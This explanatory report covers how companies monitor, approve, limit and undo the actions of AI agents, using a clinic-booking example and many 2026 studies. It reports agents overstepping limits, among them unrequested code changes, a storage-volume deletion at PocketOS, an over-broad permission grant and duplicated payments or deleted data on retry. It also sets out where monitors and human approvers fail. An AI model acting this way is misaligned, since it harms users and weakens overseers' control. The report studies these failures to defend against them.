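*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that corrects coding agents at Meta while they work. The researchers first used model judges to check 42,920 runs from five weeks of normal use and found misbehaviour in about 29%. The agent failed to follow instructions in 16% of runs, repeatedly failed at tool calls in 14%, made changes nobody had requested in 7% and got stuck in a loop in 5%. Some runs had more than one problem. The unrequested changes come closest to erroneous actions as this report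 defines them.

Wink reads the log at regular intervals without delaying the agent. If it detects misbehaviour, it adds a reminder, hidden from the engineer, to the conversation. In one run, the agent was reviewing code by hand although the engineer had asked for a particular review tool. After Wink added a reminder to use the tool, the agent used it.

Of 5,194 runs with a single reminder, 90.9% recovered, meaning that the agent made progress and did not repeat the misbehaviour in the steps that followed (usually 15). The code from a recovered run could still be wrong. A model judged which runs had recovered, and when people checked a few dozen of its verdicts, its precision was 85.7%. Some of the agents would have recovered without a reminder.

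The better evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in which Wink, active for half of the traffic, significantly reduced failed tool calls, engineers' interventions and the amount of text the models processed.

Several systems are meant to predict failure early, so that a company can stop a run before anything goes wrong. Their reported AUROC scores are between 0.85 and 0.94. This score is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

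*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a failure predictor's score can be misleading. In its example, an agent tries two tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs and rates every attempt at the second task as risky scores 0.90, even though it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

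When the researchers compared only runs of the same task by the same model, early predictors scored between 0.50 and 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. Predictions improved later in the run, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise found that a model's uncertainty clearly separates failures from successes only near the end. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) notes that a false alarm can end a run that would have succeeded.

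That threshold is meant to save computing costs. If a wrong action could delete a database, a company might reasonably act on a weaker warning. A predictor that identifies difficult tasks is also useful before the run starts, when the company can still give the task to a person or a stronger model.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them are wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the wrong actions and also flags 5% of the correct ones:

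- Of the 100 wrong actions, it flags 80 and misses 20.
- Of the 9,900 correct actions, it flags 495.
- It raises 575 alerts, of which 80, or 14%, are true.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are wrong, s the share of wrong actions the monitor catches and f the share of correct actions it flags, then

share of alerts that are true = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

At five minutes per alert, reviewing these 575 alerts would take a combined 48 hours a day, which is full-time work for six people. Most of the flagged actions would be correct, so reviewers might start dismissing alerts without reading them properly.

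When errors are rare, most of a monitor's alerts can be false. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and a monitor catches 80 of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct actions. It would raise 495 false alarms, and only 14% of its alerts would be true. Catching all 100 errors would raise that share to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 45%. The share falls as the agent makes fewer errors, to under 2% if only 0.1% of its actions were wrong.

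The company could check only high-stakes actions, such as cancellations and deletions, or add a second monitor. The table's figures were calculated assuming 500 high-stakes actions a day and a second monitor as accurate as the first.

| What the company checks | Wrong actions flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 actions, one monitor | 80 of 100 | 495 | 14% |
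| 500 high-stakes actions, 1% of them wrong | 4 of 5 | 25 | 14% |
| 500 high-stakes actions, 5% of them wrong | 20 of 25 | 24 | 46% |
| All actions, both of two independent monitors must flag | 64 of 100 | 25 | 72% |
| The same, but the monitors' errors are correlated (0.21) | 67 of 100 | 124 | 35% |
| All actions, either of two independent monitors may flag | 96 of 100 | 965 | 9% |

Checking only high-stakes actions cuts the work from 575 alerts to about 29. It doesn't make each alert more reliable unless these actions go wrong more often than others. The company also leaves the remaining 9,500 actions unchecked, and they contain most of the errors.

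Requiring two independent monitors to agree removes 95% of the false alarms but lets 36 errors through instead of 20. Independence is hard to achieve if both monitors are language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. If the two monitors' misses and false alarms were this correlated, the share of alerts that flag real errors would fall from 72% to 35%.

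A second signal is more likely to be independent if it is of a different kind. For example, a model judge reads the conversation, while a reconciliation program reads the calendar. But two signals that detect different errors will rarely flag the same action. If the agent misunderstood a date, reconciliation would never confirm the judge's alert, so the clinic would have to act on either signal alone and accept more false alarms. The patient's reply to a text that gives the full date would be a better second signal, because she knows which Friday she meant.

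The company also has to measure its own monitor's error rates, which can change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) explains that each new version of an agent changes what the judge has to assess, so the judge's error rates can shift even if the judge itself hasn't changed. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample in which each run has a known chance of selection, but the paper does not test its full procedure with live judges.

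The sample has to include actions that the monitor did not flag. In the example, there are 9,425 of these a day, and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers who check 100 of them every day will find about six errors a month. That is enough for a rough estimate of how many errors the monitor misses, provided the reviewers recognise wrong dates.

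## Checks before an action takes effect

Most monitors report an error after the agent has made it. A check between the agent's tool call and the change in the calendar can stop a wrong booking before it affects anybody. Software or a person can make this check.

### Rules for the booking call

A format check accepts any well-formed date, so it would let through every wrong booking in the clinic example. Stricter rules check the booking against the clinic's calendar, or require the agent to supply additional information that would conflict with a wrong booking.

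CareConnect's booking tool, for example, takes a slot identifier instead of a date and time, so the agent doesn't have to convert times and can't book a slot that doesn't exist. Long random identifiers are safer than consecutive numbers because a miscopied one will almost certainly match no slot. If the slots at 9:00 and 9:15 are numbered 1041 and 1042, an agent that gets one digit wrong can book the wrong slot.

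The agent can still search the wrong day, but a lookup that returns two weeks of slots, each with its weekday and date, would at least show it that there are two Fridays to choose from.

The clinic can also require the agent to state the weekday with the date, and have software check that they match. If the agent writes "Friday 29 October 2026", the software rejects the call because the 29th is a Thursday. This check also catches an agent that takes its weekdays from the 2025 calendar, and it catches most swaps of day and month. In 2026, 132 dates become another valid date when day and month are swapped, and 120 of them move to a different weekday.

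However, the weekday rule misses an error of exactly one week. Both 23 and 30 October are Fridays, so the "next Friday" mistake passes the check. The rule also fails if the agent works out the weekday from the date it is about to book instead of taking it from the patient's request, because the weekday and the date will then always agree.

Rules about opening hours and doctors' working days catch some of the remaining errors, but only by chance. If the agent stores a 9:00 appointment as 8:00, the software will reject it only if the clinic opens after 8:00.

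The wording of a rejection also matters. *Affora* (2026), which tests interface designs on agents that operate software, found that agents recovered better when the interface stated the remedy explicitly. An agent that learns only that the weekday and date don't match may change "Friday" to "Thursday" and book the 29th. It is more likely to book the right date if the message tells it to recheck the patient's request or ask her.

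In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends using a fixed script for critical steps such as database updates. The agent decides what needs doing, and the script carries out known steps with specified credentials and records what changed. The script makes execution consistent, but it will still carry out a wrong decision, such as a booking for the wrong Friday.

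### Previews and read-back

A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour drafts and dry runs, which work out the result of an action without carrying it out.

The preview should come from the system that will make the change, because the agent may describe what it intended rather than what will happen. Delta's assistant correctly restated what McCarthy wanted, but both of her flights were cancelled. A preview from the ticketing software could have listed both flights and the refund of all 32,400 miles, and she could have refused. This would have worked even if the fault lay in the ticketing software, as long as the preview and the cancellation used the same code.

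The simplest preview of a booking is a read-back, in which the software asks the patient to confirm "Friday 30 October 2026 at 9:00, in nine days' time" before the booking takes effect. She knows which Friday she meant, so she can catch the one-week error that the weekday rule misses. If the software only repeated her own words, "next Friday at 9", she would say yes whichever date the agent had chosen.

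| Check | Thursday 29 October labelled Friday | Friday 23 October instead of the 30th | 30 October at 8:00 instead of 9:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Weekday rule | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Opening hours | Catches it only if the clinic is closed on Thursdays | Misses it | Catches it only if the clinic opens after 8:00 |
| Full read-back | Catches it if the patient pays attention | Catches it if the patient pays attention | Catches it if the patient pays attention |

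The software should ask this question every time, because models are poor at deciding when to ask. In one condition of *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B cancelled a record although another one also matched the request. In 63% of the runs where it did so, its final message mentioned the other match, but only after the cancellation. Other models asked unnecessarily. Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear instructions, and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a question asked after an irreversible action only notifies the user and gives them no control.

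Read-back also misses some errors. A distracted patient may confirm wrong details, and she can't know if the agent has moved someone else's appointment to free her slot. A clinic could estimate how well read-back works by counting how many patients correct the date when they hear it and how many still arrive on the wrong day.

### How many errors people catch

A patient can confirm the details of her own appointment, but most approval steps require a supervisor to judge an agent's plan, command or finished work. Controlled experiments show that people often miss errors when they review these.

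In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that broke a written requirement but passed the compulsory checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they didn't fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

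In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but their extra checks were often too general, such as running the supplied example again. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a bill. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The 39% success rate depends heavily on the choice of defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

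Approving a plan in advance may not work much better. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, including a TV repair appointment and a flight booking. Some could edit the agent's plan, some approved or changed each action, some did both and some did neither. The agent carried out 54% of the tasks correctly without their involvement and 56% when they did both. The plan for the repair appointment was flawed, but more than 90% of those who couldn't edit it said they trusted it.

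Human involvement helped with some tasks and harmed others. When people approved each step of a trip to Japan, success rose from 6% to 23%, because some of them corrected the agent's choice of itinerary. Success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited a correct plan for setting an alarm. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, so these success rates are out of date.

A plan can also be too general to reveal an error. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a later tool call. For example, the plan "Find a free slot next Friday and book it" doesn't show which date the agent will use, so a reviewer can't tell whether it has the wrong Friday.

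### What the reviewer sees

Reviewers do better when they can see more of the relevant facts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) showed each of 80 volunteers one of four displays and asked them to approve or refuse 12 requests. Half the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor raw invoice data when the user had allowed only totals.

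| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

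The benefit of the last display is uncertain. After adjustment, people who saw it approved forbidden requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who saw the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. The forbidden requests came from simulated attacks and made up half of all requests. A receptionist who sees one wrong booking in a thousand would probably be less alert than the people in the study.

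A clearer display can also make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people judged an agent's finished answers, half of which were wrong. With a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small study. People took 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer, compared with 271 with the old display. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the old display.

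The researchers suggest that green check marks may have contributed, because the display showed one beside every requirement the agent marked as met, even when the agent was wrong. In an earlier study by the same team, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. Previews from the system of record avoid this problem.

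Many products show far less than these displays. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in use show only a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not explained what the command would do to their files.

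### Automation bias and repeated prompts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Suppose the clinic's agent gets 999 bookings in 1,000 right and a receptionist must approve each one. She will typically approve hundreds of correct bookings between mistakes, and each one gives her more reason to think checking is a waste of time.

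The bias also affects experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. In 29 others, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The safety report also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took more work.

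Vigilance may fade quickly after a visible error. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

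In a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a model reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

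The company published these figures about its own product to explain why the automatic check was becoming the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The announcement doesn't include the number of safe commands the automatic check would have blocked in the same test. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas a wrong appointment looks normal.

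Frequent prompts also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work. But in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast.

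### When to ask for approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during a run because tests can't cover every sequence of actions and reviews of finished output miss errors. The PocketOS deletion supports this argument, since Railway carried out the command without asking anyone and nobody had a chance to stop it. People can also supply facts that the software lacks, such as which Friday a patient means.

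The experiments may not predict how well approval works in deployment. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. People might be more careful with their own data, but they also encounter errors less often than participants in an experiment do.

Human approval takes time, catches a small share of errors and can create false confidence. Dissanayake and colleagues add that a person who approves work without understanding it is still formally responsible for the result. On this evidence, a company shouldn't rely on a human approver as its main defence against errors that look normal. It can still ask people questions they can answer, and ask rarely enough that they keep reading the requests.

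A compromise is for the agent to ask for approval only before actions that could be damaging or hard to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that logging and a later check may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and ten of them could do serious damage. If it asks about all 200, most of the ten will probably come after the fiftieth prompt, by which point Anthropic's testers were catching about 5% of dangerous commands. If it asks only about the ten, the detection rate might stay near 17%. The reviewer would still miss most dangerous commands, so a company also needs other safeguards for these actions.

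The company has to decide in advance which actions could do enough damage to need approval, and build that requirement into the tools. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so it might not have asked for approval if it had been left to decide. A rule that every deletion of a storage volume needs approval applies whatever the agent guesses.

The timing of checks matters in long tasks. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Most runs contained a planted error. The agent asked for confirmation either only at the end or also at intermediate points. A formula set these points to minimize the expected total time, given how long a check takes, how long it takes to find and redo a mistake, and the probability that each step is correct.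 The shopping agent had eight steps and an 87.5% chance of getting each one right, so it would finish without an error 34% of the time.

Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The formula counts only time, so it would give a misplaced item in a cart the same weight as a deleted database if both took equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

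A company can also have people review the cases in which the agent seems most likely to be wrong. The number of cases they need to review depends on more than the agent's accuracy. Wang and colleagues at Villanova cite a study in which two systems with almost the same accuracy needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability target.

IT Brew describes a confirmation step in a deployed scheduling agent. CJ Combs, an AI consultant, helped a company connect its sales team's calendars to its customer records. The agent might arrange a meeting with the wrong person, so it now shows the proposed schedule and asks "Are you sure?" The report gives no figure for how many mistakes this step has caught.

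### Narrow permissions

A permission limits what an agent can do even if it makes a bad decision. The clinic's agent only needs to look up free slots and book one for the patient it is talking to, so its account shouldn't allow it to move other patients' appointments, delete records or change opening hours. With limits like these, the gym agent could not have removed another member from the waitlist, and the agent in TheAgentCompany could not have changed the staff directory. A limit of one new booking per conversation would also stop duplicates when a software fault runs a tool twice.

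Narrow permissions don't prevent a booking on the wrong Friday, because the agent needs the same permission to book either date. But the clinic can limit the agent's account to holding slots, and have a separate program turn a hold into a booking once the patient has confirmed the full date. This prevents the agent from completing a booking without reading the date back to the patient.

Permissions tend to widen once people start work. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a permission prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule that allowed practically any command. Narrow limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but says each new capability needs configuring.

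Agents can also make mistakes when they set permissions for others. In one example at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to grant read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full control over the whole account. The automatic check blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

### Gradual release

A company can also limit the damage by giving the agent real work in stages. In the first stage, the clinic's agent proposes a booking for each request, but a receptionist makes the booking. She should choose a slot before she sees the proposal, because otherwise automation bias may make the agent look more accurate than it is. The clinic then asks the patient whenever the receptionist and the agent disagree. It should also check some bookings on which they agree, since both may have misunderstood "next Friday" in the same way.

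If an agent makes no errors in n independent cases at this stage, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n. The clinic would need about 300 cases without an error to conclude that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

In the next stage, the agent handles a small random share of real requests. If staff give it only the easy ones, its error rate will look too low. The clinic also sets an error rate at which it will stop the agent. Suppose the clinic group handles 10,000 bookings a month, gives the agent 5% of them and tolerates an error rate of 0.5%. The agent would then make 2.5 errors a month on average at the tolerated rate. If the clinic stops it at the sixth error in a month, the rule works as follows:

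| True error rate | Expected errors in 500 bookings | Chance that the clinic stops the agent that month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 1% | 5 | 38% |
| 2% | 10 | 93% |

The rule rarely stops an acceptable agent and usually stops one with four times the tolerated error rate, but it often fails to stop one with twice that rate in the first month. It also works only if the clinic finds the errors. If the clinic hears about only half of them, an agent with a 2% error rate will appear to have a 1% rate, and the chance of stopping it falls from 93% to 38%. During this stage, it may therefore be worth contacting every patient whose booking the agent made.

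Anthropic introduced its automatic check in stages, starting with a research preview for one subscription plan, announced in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 the company made the check the default on several plans but left it optional for large organisations, and in October it announced an extension to most of its Claude apps. The software returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This rule applies only within a single session, and the August announcement gives no error rate at which Anthropic would reverse the whole release.

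## Undoing errors and what they cost

No check stops every wrong action, so a company also needs a way to repair the ones that get through. Sometimes it can restore the earlier state from a saved copy. If it can't, it may be able to offset the error with what engineers call a compensating action, such as a refund, but some errors can't be repaired either way.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever repairs the error already has the power to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen the changed state or acted on it.

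| Wrong action by the clinic's agent | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a note that nobody has read since | Restore the old note | Nothing |
| Books 23 October, and a reminder text goes out | Move the booking and send a second text | The patient may follow the first text |
| Charges a patient twice | Refund one payment | She went without the money for some days |
| Emails test results to the wrong person | None | The recipient has read them |

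Waghmare and Sufi also drafted provisional labels for 536 tools that agents can call, 203 of which do more than read data. They labelled 31 of the 203 as exactly restorable and 115 as hardest to undo, a class that includes anything sent to outsiders. Sufi later reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and judged only two exactly restorable. The ratings differed partly because it is often unclear whether an outsider might have noticed the change.

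### Saved copies, compensating actions and delays

A snapshot is a copy of a whole system at one moment, while a version history keeps the earlier versions of each record. Suppose the clinic takes a snapshot at noon, the agent makes a wrong booking at one o'clock, and a receptionist notices at three. Restoring the snapshot would also erase every correct booking made since noon. With a version history, she could revert only the wrong booking.

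Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's changes to text files that a colleague had since edited. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work. Merging the changes preserved the colleague's edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left edits that overlapped with the agent's unresolved. In a similar test, deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also removed a row that someone else had added.

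Some commercial products offer snapshots for undoing agents' changes. According to IT Brew, Rubrik released a "rewind" function in August 2025 for files, databases and code. Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

Some actions can only be undone by compensation, which means taking another action to reverse their effect. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and then finds that no car is available. It has to cancel the hotel and the flight so that the customer isn't charged for a trip she can't take. The software needs a log of what succeeded, a "cancel" function for each "book" function, and the confirmation numbers. It generally cancels the most recent step first, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

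Delaying an agent's action can make repair unnecessary. The software accepts the request but waits before carrying it out, so that someone can cancel it. Railway now does this with deletions. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent could overwrite good records of completed jobs. A consultant added a second agent that collects new records in a temporary buffer and alerts an employee, who can undo a mistake. A delay helps only if someone checks the pending action. It can also do harm, for instance if the last seat on a flight sells out in the meantime.

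### When a request may already have gone through

Suppose the clinic's agent charges a patient's card and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may charge her twice, but if it doesn't, the clinic may never be paid.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate charges if both the requesting software and the payment service use it properly. It is a unique label, such as "deposit-4711", that the software attaches to a request. The payment service stores the label with the result. When a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again.

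*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested agents by dropping the confirmation after an action had taken effect. Without this fault, two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks. When the fault was added to the trials in which they had succeeded, they recovered only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of all trials.

Adding keys lowered that figure only to 45.4%, because just three of the twelve workflows used a service that recognised them. In those three, the agents produced no duplicates and always recovered. For wire transfers, the recovery rate rose from 65% to 100%.

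The agent must also use the same key on the second attempt. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to carry out several actions, such as filling a cart and placing an order. When a program fails halfway, the agent rewrites it and runs it again, although some of the actions have already taken effect. In 30 of 143 such cases, the agent then did further harm. It duplicated an action in 20 cases, deleted the user's data in four, and took a wrong new action in six, such as ordering the wrong product. In none of the 30 cases had the agent repaired the harm by the end of the run. After weighting the sample, the paper estimates that agents do further harm in 24.6% of such cases, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Nearly all the cases come from a simulated shopping application, and most involve older or small models.

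A small model then supplied its own keys in 17 of these situations, with no detectable reduction in harm. The model often gave a repeated action a new key, so the software treated the action as a new request.

Software can instead derive the key from the contents of the request, such as the product and quantity. On the recorded runs, this would have matched every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful cases. But in 30 cases it would also have matched actions that the task required, such as putting a product back in a cart that the agent had emptied. At the clinic, it might block a parent from paying the same fee for a second child.

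It may be better for the software around the model to create one key for each intended payment and reuse it for every retry. The key would not prevent or correct a wrong first action, such as a booking for 23 October when that is the wrong Friday.

An idempotency key lets a payment system recognize a repeated request and avoid charging twice. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a new checkout standard that requires a key when software uses its ordinary web interface, but not when an agent makes the same purchase through a tool call. In a mathematical model of the protocol, repeating the tool call can repeat the payment and the order. The paper doesn't report that this has happened to a customer.

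### Why a restored agent may pay twice

Many agent programs save checkpoints, so a user can return the agent to an earlier point after a crash or a mistake. A checkpoint typically contains the conversation and sometimes the agent's files, but not the state of a bank or a booking service.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so it has no record of having paid. It makes the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank treats it as a separate payment. In the paper's tests, which used a simulated bank and one model, the agent repeated the transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The paper is mainly about attackers who cause such crashes on purpose, but an accidental crash could have the same effect.

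In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a data-cleaning agent that updates a database and writes a local report of its changes. If a user restores only the local files, the report disappears but the database changes remain.

Their system, Planarian, therefore combines snapshots of the agent's own computer with compensating actions for outside services. Before it changes a database, it saves the affected rows. It undoes changes in reverse order and refuses any request it couldn't later undo. The prototype does this only for databases and assumes nobody else is changing the same data. It added 3% to the time for 50 database tasks, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often it repaired real errors by agents.

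Wang and colleagues at Villanova reviewed several recovery systems from 2026, including Planarian, and concluded that they all still depend on how the outside service handles actions that have already taken effect. For example, restoring a checkpoint won't recover the price of a plane ticket if the airline doesn't offer refunds.

### Trials of undo systems

Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found such a method in only 27 of 435 works, and methods that reverse effects on the outside world were even rarer.

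AgentRewind returns an agent's files and conversation to the same earlier point and adds a note about what went wrong. In one of the larger trials, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026, *AgentRewind*) tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks when it could only carry on from its mistakes, and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The researchers built this test themselves, and the agent received feedback after each failed submission on which requirement to fix first, which deployed agents rarely get. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench, which other researchers built, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%.

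Restoring only an agent's conversation can be worse than restoring nothing. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the conversation but not the files, success on their own test fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for agents that continued without restoring anything. The files still contained changes that were no longer in the agents' conversation history.

AgentRewind also rescued 30% of 50 stuck runs, compared with 8% when the same runs carried on without it. The 30% rate is close to the Villanova estimate that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs (37%), although the samples differ. Restoring at the first sign of trouble could waste work, since *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents repair many local errors themselves, typically within two steps.

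AgentRewind can't undo anything outside the agent's workspace. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tests compensating actions. The agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the first two. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary agent failed in all three runs, even when its prompt explained how to recover. An earlier system, *SagaLLM* (2025), succeeded in one run, and RAC succeeded in two. With GPT-5.4, every system failed in all three runs. Perera and colleagues suspect that the stronger model hallucinated, but three runs are too few to say much about either model.

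Undo software can also do harm. When Perera and colleagues ran SagaLLM without its usual limits on another task, it made about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before stopping. If RAC can't find a "cancel" function that matches a tool, it treats the tool as having no lasting effects, which would be wrong for a tool that sends emails.

### When a check is worth its cost

A company can compare the cost of a check with the losses it prevents. A check that costs r per action pays for itself when

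p × d × (L − E) > r

where p is the error rate, d the share of errors the check catches, L the cost of an error found late, and E the cost of one found early.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 bookings and gets 1% of them wrong. An error costs $200 if found late and $10 if found early. A check catches 80% of errors and costs $0.50 per booking. All figures in this example are illustrative.

Without the check, ten late errors cost the company $2,000. With it, the company pays $980: $500 for checking, $80 for the eight errors it catches and $400 for the two it misses. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.33%, which is the $0.50 cost of each check divided by the average saving per error (80% of $190).

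False alarms add to the cost. If the check also flags a share f of the correct actions, and clearing each false alarm costs c, the condition becomes

p × d × (L − E) > r + (1 − p) × f × c

With a false-alarm rate (f) of 5% and a cost (c) of $3 per false alarm, the total rises by about $149 and the break-even error rate rises to about 0.43%. The check would lose money if each false alarm cost more than about $20, which could happen if some patients gave up and went elsewhere.

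| Case | Cost without the check | Cost with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2,000 | $980 |
| With false alarms at $3 each | $2,000 | $1,129 |
| A good undo system cuts the cost of a late error to $60 | $600 | $700 |
| The company bears only $50 of each late error | $500 | $680 |

The third row shows that undo systems and checks are partly substitutes. If the company can repair late errors cheaply, it has less reason to check every booking. But an undo system can't replace checks on actions that can't be undone. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a database once in 100,000 deletions, at a cost of $500,000. The same check would then save about $4 per deletion, eight times what it costs.

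In the last row, customers bear most of the loss. The check would still save $1,020 overall, but the company would spend $180 more than it saved for itself, so it has a financial reason not to check. The law can change this by making the company pay for more of the harm.

### Who bears the loss

The user is often the first to bear the loss from an agent's error. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays users' complaints on X about Instinct, an assistant that they can connect to their credit card. One man reported a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant booking he hadn't authorised. Another user said the assistant cancelled a flight after being asked about its cancellation terms.

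US federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. It also lets cardholders dispute billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived, generally within 60 days of the statement. But a charge is unauthorised only if whoever made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. A user who connects a card to an agent has arguably given it some authority, so the bank may reject a claim that the agent's purchase was unauthorised. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky.

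The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every state has adopted, lets people cancel the effect of a mistake they made while dealing with a business's automated system if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. A clinic that reads back the full date therefore also protects itself, because the patient has had a chance to correct any mistake.

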